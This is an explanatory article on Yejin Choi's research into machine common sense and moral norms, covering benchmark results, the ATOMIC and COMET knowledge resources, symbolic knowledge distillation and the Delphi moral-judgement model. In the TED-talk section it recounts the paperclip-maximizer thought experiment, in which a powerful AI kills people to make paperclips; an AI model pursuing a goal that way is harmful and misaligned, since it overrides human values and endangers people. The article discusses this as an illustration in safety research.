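# Yejin Choi's program on machine common sense and moral norms as a route to safe AI

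## Why Choi argues that safe AI needs common sense

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who works on giving machines common sense and a grasp of human norms. In her field, common sense means the everyday knowledge of how things, people and events work that people share but rarely state. A norm is a shared expectation about what one should or should not do, whether moral (do not steal) or merely social (do not take phone calls in a cinema). Choi argues that AI cannot be safe without both common sense and a grasp of norms. Her research group spent several years trying to supply them through collections of everyday facts, small models that learned from those collections, and Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgements. Her case depends on whether a machine can know what people know and approve of, and on whether that knowledge makes it behave well. These two questions call for different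 evidence.

Choi did most of this work while she was both a professor at the University of Washington and a senior research director at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, where she oversaw the Mosaic project, according to TED Radio Hour's *The not-so-intelligent side of artificial intelligence* (2023). Mosaic's subject was common sense. In her essay *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022), Choi recalled that until several years earlier the word was taboo for anyone who wanted to be taken seriously in mainstream AI research. Attitudes changed while she worked. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, opened a program called Machine Common Sense, and in 2022 the MacArthur Foundation awarded Choi a fellowship.

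She moved to Stanford University in January 2025. On 24 September 2025 she briefed the United Nations Security Council. In her text, *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (2025), she asked governments to fund smaller AI systems that learn from far less data, shared public datasets and computing, and systems that reflect the values of more than one culture. In November 2026 she and Carlos Guestrin, also a Stanford professor, launched Noeri, a startup that builds specialized AI for companies and for scientific research. It raised $110 million in a round that Menlo Ventures led and the chipmaker Nvidia joined, as Dina reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026). The founders set out their aims in an essay, *The Plural of Intelligence*, which contrasts many AIs, built and owned by the people who know a problem best, with a single superintelligence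 "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots." Choi's preference for many smaller systems over one very large one was already part of her argument about safety before she started the company.

### What nobody bothers to write down

Choi's argument is about language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and write. In a podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?* (2024), she explained that they are trained in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of internet text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The second phase, post-training, includes fine-tuning,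 which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers that people have written. In this phase, people also mark the model's answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the ones they liked more likely.

Pre-training can teach a model only what text reveals, and people do not write down what everyone knows. In a New York Times interview, *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear* (Marchese, 2022), Choi called common sense "the dark matter of intelligence." Ordinary matter makes up about 5% of the universe. The rest is dark matter and dark energy, which nobody can see but which physicists infer from the behavior of ordinary matter. Choi compares ordinary matter to what people say and write, and dark matter to the unspoken knowledge that lets them understand each other. Her example was the number of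 eyes on a horse, which everyone knows and hardly anyone has reason to mention. She speculated that a large fraction of human knowledge goes unstated, but said that nobody knows how much.

A list of rules would not fill the gap, because everyday rules have too many exceptions. A programmer can write down that birds fly and penguins do not, but newly hatched birds, injured birds, caged birds and birds covered in oil do not fly either, and people can think of such cases without having heard of them. A conclusion such as "this bird can fly" holds only until a new fact overturns it. Choi's essay illustrates the point with a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters running down a tunnel. Viewers immediately infer that one is chasing the other, that the pursuer is hostile and that the one in front is afraid, even though the two faces are identical. They draw these conclusions from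 background knowledge, and would drop them on learning that the monsters were rehearsing a dance.

### The argument of the 2023 TED talk

Choi made the connection with safety most fully in a TED talk of 2023, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*. She did not number her steps, but they come to this:

1. Language models lack common sense, at least of the robust kind that people have.
2. Larger models and more raw text from the web will not supply it.
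3. A capable system without common sense and norms will pursue its goals in harmful ways.
4. Developers should therefore teach machines common sense and norms explicitly.

To support her claim that models lack common sense, Choi cited questions she had put to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model and could pass the bar exam. She asked how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five pieces take five hours. GPT-4 answered thirty hours, although clothes on a line dry side by side and would still take five. She also asked whether cycling over a bridge that hangs above nails, screws and broken glass would cause a flat tire. GPT-4 answered that it very likely would, apparently having failed to work out that the tires never touch the glass.

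Choi conceded that large models acquire more everyday knowledge as they grow, but said they still made mistakes a child would not. She did not think adding similar questions to the training data really solved this, since people get such questions right without practicing on them. She compared the faith in scale to trying to reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building taller an inch at a time. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected on stage that recent progress had been much faster than that comparison implied. Choi agreed that scale brings "real learning" but said that nobody yet knew whether scale alone would be enough. Even if it were, she doubted that people would want models that only a few companies could afford to build.

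Choi illustrates the danger with the paperclip maximizer, philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a powerful AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, kills people to use them as raw material. She attributes this to the machine's lack of a basic understanding of human values. Telling it not to kill people would not solve the problem, because it might then kill all the trees, and the list of things it must not do (steal, lie, spread false news) is endless. Common sense is supposed to cover what the list leaves out. Choi did not present the story as a forecast, and had told Marchese a few months earlier that the example did not worry her as such, and that deploying a "stupid" AI to optimize one thing would be "more of a human error than an A.I. error."

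In the talk, Choi proposed two remedies, open training data and smaller models. She distinguished raw web text, which carries racism, sexism and misinformation, from examples that people write for training and from human judgements of a model's answers. By 2023 the leading companies were using all three, but they kept the written examples and the judgements secret. Choi wanted such data open so that outsiders could inspect it, correct it and check whose norms it contains, and she said that her own teams published theirs. She wanted smaller models partly because universities and nonprofits could then build and examine them, and she pointed to her group's method of distilling the everyday knowledge in a very large model into a much smaller one. TED describes the talk as a case for "smaller AI systems trained on human norms and values." Choi guessed that scale helps up to a point, after which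 improvement has to come from something else.

The first two steps are claims about what models know, and researchers can check them with tests.

### Do language models still lack common sense?

Choi's group had built such a test four years before the talk. *WinoGrande* (2019) grew out of the older Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader needs everyday knowledge to tell whom or what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 language models were scoring above 90% on the older test, but Choi's group did not believe that those models had common sense and suspected that the questions contained accidental clues.

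A WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) reprints one: Ian volunteered to eat Dennis's menudo (a tripe soup) after already having a bowl, because _ despised eating intestine. The answer is Dennis. Replacing "despised" with "enjoyed" changes the answer to Ian but leaves the grammar the same, so grammar alone can't determine the answer.

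*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how the team made the questions. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site wrote about 44,000 of them, starting from randomly chosen topics to vary the sentences. Other workers checked that people found the sentences unambiguous. An algorithm called AfLite then removed questions that a machine could answer from surface patterns. It used an existing language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removed questions that more than 75% of the classifiers answered correctly. After many rounds, 12,282 questions remained.

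People scored 94% on the resulting test, and the best model of the day scored 79.1%. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects later scores, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the highest, which was achieved by UNICORN. Researchers at AI2 had fine-tuned that model on common-sense questions.

| System | WinoGrande score | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | *WinoWhat* |
| Best model in 2019 | 79.1% | *WinoWhat* |
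| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 69.2% | *WinoWhat* |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 80.2% | *WinoWhat* |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 83.7% | *WinoWhat* |
| GPT-4, with a few examples in the prompt | 87.5% | *WinoWhat* |
| UNICORN | 91.2% | *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* |

By early 2022, UNICORN scored within three points of people, and models have little room left to improve on tests of this type. In October 2026, *General Decision Models* (2026) reported that a model with only 27 billion weights scored 93.5% on HellaSwag and 91% on CommonsenseQA. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about ordinary life. Both figures come from samples of 200 questions.

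It is unclear how much common sense these scores measure. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* contrasts UNICORN's 91.2% with what it calls "little progress in commonsense reasoning" and objects that many WinoGrande sentences are not proper Winograd schemas. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this doubt in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 openly available models on WinoGrande and three similar benchmarks, and then on eight tasks that require unstated knowledge in a richer setting, such as recognizing sarcasm or an indirect request. If the benchmarks measure a general ability, models that score well on them should also do well on the tasks, beyond what their size and their scores on unrelated tests would predict.

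That held clearly for two of the eight, one about people who hold false beliefs and one about following physical events through a story and noticing what could not have happened. The benchmarks poorly predicted performance on sarcasm, and a test of social reasoning predicted performance on social tasks hardly better than on physical ones. Some of the task sets were small (one had 31 items), and the models, with at most 72 billion weights, were well behind the best of 2026. Still, given this finding, neither a high WinoGrande score nor the low scores of 2019 can establish whether a model has common sense in general.

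Choi kept testing models on the clothes question after the talk, as she described in the Quanta interview. ChatGPT soon answered it correctly. When she reordered the clauses, GPT-4 failed again, but a month or two later it answered that version correctly too. Then she asked about a shirt that dries in three hours and trousers that dry in five, and the model went back to multiplying. By this time, July 2024, she said that GPT-4 had "a lot of common sense" and that she had seen nothing like it in AI before. But the model was still brittle, because it could answer a question correctly and then fail when the wording changed.

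*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure brittleness. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. Each family began with a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and that an ordinary person would find it absurd to fail. The team then ran 18 models several times on every variant. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They solved every family when credited with their best result over several tries, but averaged 86% when required to be right every time, across repeated runs and variants.

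Part of that drop would occur even if errors fell at random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions also came from a search for failures, so they overstate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. But a person would expect to get all four versions of a very easy question right. The gap between best and consistent performance was 7.6 percentage points for the steadiest model and 80.1 for the least steady. Choi's complaint about the shirt and the trousers still holds in a weaker form. On easy questions, the best models of late 2026 are nearly always right but less dependable than their scores on a single try suggest.

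Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, so most of the errors are no longer about laundry or bridges. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Only 16 of the 544 questions are classed as commonsense and physical reasoning, so the exam mainly tests reliability, and only to a small extent common sense as Choi defines it.

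SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning in text with more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers used to report that people beat every model, the closest being Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since struck out that claim on their site.

Pictures are harder to judge, because a wrong answer can come from not seeing or from not understanding. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reported counting accuracies of 4.6% to 27.5%, even in models that do well overall, but miscounting is hardly a lack of common sense. Other failures are more like the example of the monsters in the tunnel. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from a test of what people infer from a scene without thinking. Three leading models answered on all three attempts that the people around a parked aircraft were visitors,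 though its open access panels suggest a crew at work. They also answered that the chains of a plough in use were slack. Elorian builds visual AI and chose the examples, so they show that such failures occur, but not how often.

In text, the claim that language models lack common sense was fair in 2019 and arguable in 2023, but it is wrong now. Good evidence still supports the weaker claim that their common sense is less consistent than a person's and gets worse when they have to interpret visual input.

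### Can scale and more text supply it?

The claim that scale will not help has held up less well than the rest of the diagnosis. The Llama 2 results contradict the strong version, that size does little, since a model ten times larger from the same family scored 11 points higher on WinoGrande. Other results support the weaker version, that size is not everything. Gemma 2 beat the larger Llama 2 with well under half the weights, though as a later model it may also have been trained on more text. UNICORN, which was fine-tuned for the task, outscored GPT-4, as Choi would have predicted. But fine-tuning on a benchmark's own kind of question also teaches a model that benchmark's quirks, so the comparison somewhat favors UNICORN.

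The other idea is that raw web text is not enough. The success of current models cannot refute this, because they are not trained on raw web text alone. Choi pointed out in 2023 that the newest systems also learned from specially written examples and human judgements, which companies would be unlikely to pay for if web text were enough. Web text is also no longer a clean test, because some of it is common sense that people wrote down on purpose. Choi told Quanta that ChatGPT had been trained on the collection of everyday facts that her laboratory had put online.

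Both ideas assume that a model cannot learn from text what text does not contain. But Choi's own comparison suggests that unspoken rules leave traces in text. Physicists know about dark matter because it bends light and moves the matter they can see, and Choi said in the TED talk that unspoken rules likewise "influence the way people use and interpret language." If so, learning those rules would help a model predict language. For example, few writers state that a horse has two eyes, but many mention a mare that is blind in one eye and sees well enough with the other. A model that had the number wrong would predict such sentences badly. Similarly, a model could learn that clothes hung out together dry at the same time if enough stories have someone hang out a whole wash in the morning and take it in after lunch.

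Choi granted part of this in 2024, when she said that models learn facts that appear online but are less likely to learn those that nobody says out loud. This is a difference of degree, since some facts leave stronger traces in text than others, and it may explain why the model got the clothes question wrong. Text about washing supports the answer of five hours, but the question is worded like a school arithmetic problem, where the numbers nearly always scale, and the model followed that pattern instead. If so, the text already contained the knowledge, but early models lacked a reliable way to use it. The results of Kelly and colleagues fit this account, since letting a model reason for longer before answering helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures.

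The reply has less force for pictures. Even plentiful text about horses and washing lines cannot settle whether the chains in a particular photograph are taut. Current models train on images as well as text and still make most of their elementary mistakes on images. Choi told the Security Council that children get their common sense from observing the world and not from "reading endless words", and she asked for systems that learn in a similar way. The visual failures are consistent with that proposal, but also with the possibility that models simply need more and better pictures. Neither Humanity's First Exam nor the other tests can distinguish between these explanations.

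## Teaching machines everyday knowledge: ATOMIC, COMET and distillation

Between 2018 and 2021, Choi's group tried to supply the everyday knowledge that machines lacked, rather than wait to see whether larger models would acquire it. It began with ATOMIC, a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled relations between events or things. COMET is a language model trained on ATOMIC to generate new facts of the same kind. In symbolic knowledge distillation, a large language model generates such a graph, a filter removes the bad entries, and a small model trains on the rest. All three express everyday knowledge in short English phrases, whereas most earlier projects had used formal logic.

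### Why English and not logic

In her 2022 essay, Choi argued that logic's guarantee, that valid reasoning from true premises never reaches a false conclusion, is irrelevant to everyday reasoning. People guess at the most plausible explanation of something they only partly see. A system that accepted only conclusions it was certain of would rarely conclude that one monster is chasing the other. Her larger objection was that logic doesn't scale, because someone has to supply a system's concepts and rules in advance. "There is no such oracle," she wrote, and the rules that scientists had written by hand were too few and too brittle. Adding probabilities allows uncertain conclusions, but somebody still has to write the rules.

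OpenCyc, a logical knowledge base with about two million facts, shows what she meant. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) found in *ATOMIC* that 99.8% of its relations classified things, defined terms or formatted text. A typical entry records that an associate degree in an engineering field is an associate degree. OpenCyc contained less than half a percent of the everyday events in the ATOMIC graph. Writing facts in English also had a practical advantage, because a language model has already learned a great deal about how English words relate. It can use that knowledge to learn a fact written in English, but cannot easily do so with a logical formula.

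The two approaches can be combined. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) describes a system that used COMET alongside logical rules. The point about the oracle is also weaker now that language models can write the rules. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested logical rules that language models had written for answering questions about pictures. Rules from Google's Gemini 3 scored at least 98.9% on each of eight operations, such as filtering and negation, though rules from the older Llama 3 scored only 32% on one of them. These questions need only a small set of operations, so the result does not show that logic could cover everyday life.

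### ATOMIC: if-then statements from crowdworkers

To build ATOMIC, Sap and colleagues collected 24,313 common events from stories, books, web phrases and lists of idioms. They replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY" so that an entry would apply to anyone. Workers on Mechanical Turk then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX needed to do beforehand. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four likely answers. The workers wrote in their own words because a fixed list of categories would have taken long to learn and left too much out. The team asked people instead of mining existing text because what people write about differs systematically from what happens, which is central to Choi's argument.

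Each answer became a triple: a starting event, a relation and what follows from the event. ATOMIC has nine relations. In their names, "x" stands for PersonX and "o" for others. The examples below complete the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", except the two marked "coffee", which complete "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee".

| Relation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X did it | X wanted to be nice |
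| xNeed | What X had to do first | X needs to put the coffee in the filter (coffee) |
| xAttr | How others see X | X is caring |
| xReact | How X feels afterwards | X will feel good |
| xWant | What X wants to do next | X will want to chat with Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X | X gets thanked (coffee) |
| oReact | How others feel | Y will feel flattered |
| oWant | What others want to do next | Y will want to return the compliment |
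| oEffect | What happens to others | Y will smile |

The finished graph contained 877,108 triples. Other workers reviewed a sample and judged 86.2% of the entries valid. Few of the triples overlapped with ConceptNet, the best-known knowledge graph written in ordinary language; the overlap was at most 7% for any relation.

The weakness of the design is that a triple has no context. For "PersonX drinks coffee", the workers wrote both that X needed to brew coffee and that X needed to buy it. Sap and colleagues wanted both, since either is likely, but a program can't tell from the graph which one applies in a particular case. *GLUCOSE* (2020) called ATOMIC "noncontextual" for this reason and offered a dataset that ties every inference to a particular story. *ComFact* (2022) found that simple methods for matching triples to a text often bring in irrelevant ones. One remedy, in *Paragraph-level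 Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (2020), was to use inferences about single sentences to train a model that reads the whole paragraph.

### COMET: completing triples that nobody wrote

Most events are missing from any graph, however large. Sap and colleagues had trained small neural networks on ATOMIC to fill the gaps, but people accepted fewer than half of the answers. For *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) instead started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which was already trained on English text. They fine-tuned it to write the end of a triple when given the start and the relation. Given "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent, for example, it should write "to buy clothes".

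If *s* is the starting event, *r* the relation and *o₁* to *oₙ* the words of the correct ending, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = − Σ log *P*(*oₜ* | *s*, *r*, *o₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*), summed over *t* = 1 to *n*

*P* is the probability that the model gives to the next correct word after seeing the event, the relation and the part of the ending already written. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1, each logarithm is zero and so is *L*. The lower the probabilities of the correct words, the larger *L* becomes. *L* includes only the words of the ending, so the model learns to answer questions about events, not to predict the events themselves.

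COMET generates its answers rather than looking them up, so it can respond to events that are absent from the graph. Fine-tuning teaches it what sort of answer each relation calls for, and pre-training has taught it how the words of a new event relate to other words. An experiment with ConceptNet separates the two contributions. The only training triple about mangoes recorded their use in salsa. COMET still produced "mango is a fruit", while a version with the same design but no pre-training produced "mango is a spice", a reasonable guess from the salsa triple alone.

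In their main test, Bosselut and colleagues used 100 ATOMIC events that were not in the model's training data. Workers accepted 77.5% of the model's top answers, compared with 86.2% of the entries that people had written. The model's rate varied from 92% for how PersonX would feel to 53% for what would happen to PersonX. When the model gave ten answers to each question, acceptance fell to 56%, partly because the right answer was sometimes "none", which can appear only once in a list of ten. The best of the earlier networks scored 48% on the same task.

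One answer that a rater found plausible was that someone who murders Y's wife will want to hide the body. This is sound common sense about what murderers do. Knowing whether they should do it is a different kind of knowledge, and none of the nine relations records it. The closest is xAttr, which describes how others see a person.

### Beating GPT-3, and what the ratings measure

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, enlarged the graph to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. They chose additions that language models were unlikely to have learned already. One new relation records what might prevent an event. For instance, a cat allergy may stop someone from adopting a cat. Another records the uses of objects, including odd ones such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. The team then trained a COMET on the new graph, starting from BART, a language model with about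 400 million weights. Workers accepted 84.5% of its answers, compared with 73.0% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was given a few examples in its prompt.

Hwang and colleagues took this as evidence that carefully written knowledge remains valuable however large models become, and in *Common Sense*, Choi (2023) still argued that small models with added knowledge could beat much larger ones. But the comparison gave COMET an advantage, because it had trained on many triples in exactly the form the test used, while GPT-3 had to pick up the form from its prompt.

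It is also unclear what COMET learned from the graph. Choi calls ATOMIC a textbook for language models, which implies that they take their knowledge from it. Hwang and colleagues suggested instead that the model may already have much of the knowledge, and that the triples teach it an "interface" for expressing it. Their results on obstacles fit this reading well. For events that were not in COMET's training data, GPT-2 without fine-tuning gave a plausible obstacle 1.3% of the time, and the BART-based COMET did so 85% of the time. COMET can't have memorized those answers from the graph, but it could have learned from the graph how to answer the question and drawn the content from its pre-training. If so, COMET's success is weaker evidence than it seems that ordinary text lacks common sense.

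All these scores depend on people's ratings of plausibility, which are a weak test of understanding. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, three workers graded each triple, and the team counted "sometimes/likely" as correct along with "always/often", so a bland answer can pass easily. Agreement among the raters of the graphs was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). More importantly, the raters judged each triple by itself and never checked whether the model would withdraw a conclusion when a new fact overturned it. That ability is central to common sense as Choi describes it.

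One of Choi's own demonstrations shows that COMET's inferences can be plausible in general but fit a particular case poorly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had criticized the common sense of neural language models, and in reply Choi gave COMET the sentence "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches." COMET produced the good inference that Gary wanted to start a fire, but also that he had probably needed to get a lighter. Choi counts the second inference as correct. It is plausible for people who light fires in general, but less so for Gary, who had matches.

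### Symbolic knowledge distillation: a graph written by GPT-3

People write good triples slowly and at some expense. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, put the cost of the comparable part of ATOMIC 2020 at about $40,000, or six cents a triple. They had GPT-3 write a graph ten times larger for about $6,000. They used seven of the relations, those concerned with causes and effects, and worked as follows:

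1. They showed GPT-3 ten events at a time, drawn from a pool of 100 good ones in ATOMIC 2020, and had it continue the list. This gave 165,000 new events.
2. For every event and relation, GPT-3 wrote ten endings. The prompts made the relation clear in English, for example "For this to happen, X needed to…", and included ten worked examples. After removing duplicates and fragments, the team had 6.46 million triples.
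3. People marked 10,000 of these triples as acceptable or not. The team trained a small language model, which they called the critic, to predict these judgements, and discarded the triples that it rated lowest. One kind of error it could catch was an ending that contradicts its event, as in "X cannot find his shirt, so X is wearing a shirt."
4. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the triples that remained. This student is a new COMET.

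In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that its teacher assigns to every possible answer. That is impractical when the answers are sentences, because there are too many of them, and OpenAI did not release GPT-3's full probabilities. Training the student on sentences the teacher has written approximates this matching. It also produces text that people can read and that the critic can filter before training.

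The team tried several levels of strictness. The last column gives the share of each student model's answers that people accepted on new events from ATOMIC 2020.

| Source of the training graph | Triples | Graph accuracy | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ATOMIC 2020) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
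| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the same test, lower than even the student trained on unfiltered triples. West and colleagues suggested two possible reasons but left the question open. Training may smooth out some of the teacher's errors, and the student is trained for only one task. They describe the student as 100 times smaller than GPT-3, which is true of the version that generated the events, but they used a smaller, cheaper version for the endings. They did not score GPT-3 together with the critic, because the critic might reject every answer to a question. It is therefore uncertain how much of the strict student's 14-point lead comes from the human judgements built into the critic.

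The method is in tension with Choi's doubts about large models, since it takes common sense from a model that is supposed to lack it. An unreliable source can still be useful, which partly resolves the conflict. If a model is right four times out of five, a filter can select from what it writes, and collecting the human judgements used to train the filter takes less work than writing a whole graph. Still, people accepted 78.5% of the triples before any filtering, so by 2021 a large model had already acquired much of this knowledge from text and needed only a few examples to express it. The critic only removes triples, so it can't supply true ones that GPT-3 never wrote. Choi hoped small models would free researchers from the companies that build large ones, but the approach still depends on those companies, and her group needed OpenAI's permission to release the graph.

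### What researchers still use

Researchers regularly used COMET in chatbots for emotional support, which need to infer what a person feels and wants. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of such systems published between 2020 and May 2024. It looked closely at eight that used the same collection of support conversations, five of which used COMET. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers increasingly turned to general-purpose language models, which were more flexible but raised concerns about reliability and safety.

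Some researchers still build on COMET. Qi (2026), in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, used it in a system that identifies a speaker's emotion and writes a reply. The system chose the right emotion from 32 options 46% of the time, compared with 39% for the older COMET-based system that Qi started from. Two other specialized systems did better, and the main comparison included no current large language model. Qi acknowledges that COMET's output can be noisy, and one example shows that it still misreads context. When a speaker complained that friends never pay when the bill arrives, COMET listed "to avoid paying bills" among the speaker's intentions, and "happy" and "satisfied" alongside "annoyed" and "angry" among the speaker's likely feelings.

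The structure of ATOMIC has lasted better than its contents. *Sentence Splitter* (2026) used ATOMIC 2020 as test data, and *PCoKG* (2026) lists newer graphs that follow ATOMIC's design, including one for Chinese conversation and one for emotions. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) kept ATOMIC's relations as a list of questions and had a large language model write the answers for each turn of a conversation. This method needs no stored graph and lets the model take the conversation into account, but the answers still need to be checked. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) tested whether commonsense statements written by a language model help it decide if one sentence follows from another. They helped only when they were accurate enough, and the two models in the study differed considerably in accuracy.

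Training on filtered text from a larger model has spread beyond common sense. In *CircuitSynth* (2026), a large model writes examples together with a plan of their structure, a program discards those whose plan breaks a logical rule, and a smaller model trains on the rest. West and colleagues used the same steps, but CircuitSynth's filter is exact. They needed people's judgements to train their critic because no program can verify that Y will feel flattered by a compliment.

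A student model can also learn too narrowly from its teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1, and they did very well in mathematics. But *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight student scored 50.8% on problems about formal constraints, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 69.9%. The paper attributes the gap to R1's training, which had not concentrated on such problems, so R1's output offered few good examples of them.

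## Delphi: predicting people's moral judgements

In 2021 Choi's group turned from studying what people do to studying how others judge it, and released Delphi, a language model that predicts those judgements. For "killing a bear", Delphi outputs "it's wrong." For "killing a bear to save a child", it outputs "it's okay", and for "killing a bear to please a child", it outputs "it's wrong" again. The last two inputs differ by one word, so a model can't get both right by relying on "killing" or "child" alone. The main account of the system, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

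Delphi works in two modes. In free-form mode, it takes a description of an action, or a question about one, and returns a label (positive, negative or discretionary, meaning the choice is up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude" or "you shouldn't." In yes/no mode, it takes a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and predicts whether society in general agrees ("no, women can"). Jiang and colleagues call the model descriptive because it predicts what people judge to be right, and they make no normative claim about what is right.

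### Cases before principles

The method goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". In this procedure, a philosopher presents many people with moral situations, looks for patterns in their judgements and states these patterns as principles that extend to new cases. Rawls never carried it out. Jiang and colleagues saw that crowdsourcing could now supply the judgements and a neural network could find the patterns. They call this approach bottom-up, in contrast to a top-down approach, which starts from stated principles, such as the Golden Rule, and applies them to cases.

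Delphi's researchers had two reasons for working bottom-up, from people's judgements rather than from moral principles. The first is that programs are bad at applying abstract rules when the rules conflict. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying but keeps the rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule settles which matters more. The second is that whoever builds a top-down system has to choose its principles. Learning from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values, though how much this helps depends on who those people are.

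Delphi carries out only part of Rawls's procedure, which was meant to end in principles that others could read and dispute. The patterns Delphi has found remain in its 11 billion weights. Rawls also came to think that patterns in people's judgements were not enough, since many people can share a prejudice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethical theory has to "work from both ends," sometimes changing a principle to fit people's judgements and sometimes rejecting a widely held judgement because it conflicts with justice. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Delphi does only the bottom-up part, which starts from people's judgements.

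### What Delphi learned from

The group built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's T5-11B language model that had already been fine-tuned on six sets of common-sense questions, including WinoGrande. It then fine-tuned UNICORN on moral judgements. This order follows Choi's argument that moral judgement needs common sense. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what a live wire does.

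But the common-sense stage contributed very little to the scores. An earlier, longer paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), tests a version of Delphi that skips UNICORN. That version separated bad actions from acceptable ones 93.3% of the time, against 93.5% for the full Delphi, and the two tied at 98.0% in yes/no mode. Either T5 already had enough common sense for the test, or the test rarely required more.

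The judgements come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that the group compiled from existing datasets.

| Source | Examples | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.45 million | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, the Dear Abby advice column and short stories |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories in which a character keeps or breaks a norm |
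| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, many of them offensive to a social group |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Brief everyday scenarios, chosen to be uncontroversial |

A further 28,000 examples, from a dataset called Scruples, compare pairs of actions, which is not Delphi's intended use.

People made fewer separate judgements than the total suggests. A worker on Social Chemistry might write that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. The group turned such a rule into up to six examples: the action alone, the action with its situation, each of these as a question, the rule as a statement to accept, and the rule with its judgement reversed as a statement to reject. The 1.45 million examples come from at most 292,000 rules of thumb.

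A small group of people wrote most of the Norm Bank's judgements. Social Chemistry makes up 87% of the Norm Bank, and 137 crowdworkers wrote its rules. Of these workers, 89% were white, at least 80% had some college education and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States. The workers on Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames were also mostly white, and ETHICS reports no such details. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for data from a wider population. Outsiders can at least inspect the judgements, as Choi wanted. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank to researchers who fill in a form, and the trained model on request, through the code page for *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*.

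### How well Delphi predicts judgements

The published comparison on Norm Bank cases that Delphi had not seen in training gives it a clear lead.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with 30 examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |

These scores were measured in different ways. For Delphi and for GPT-3 with examples, three crowdworkers judged whether each phrase the model wrote was plausible, and the majority decided. For GPT-3 without examples, the group checked only the label to which the model gave the highest probability. In free-form mode, that label was right 52.3% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 66.1%. A score below that baseline suggests that the test did not capture what GPT-3 had learned. Delphi's score also depends on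 the measure. Its accuracy was 80.4% at classifying actions as positive, discretionary or negative.

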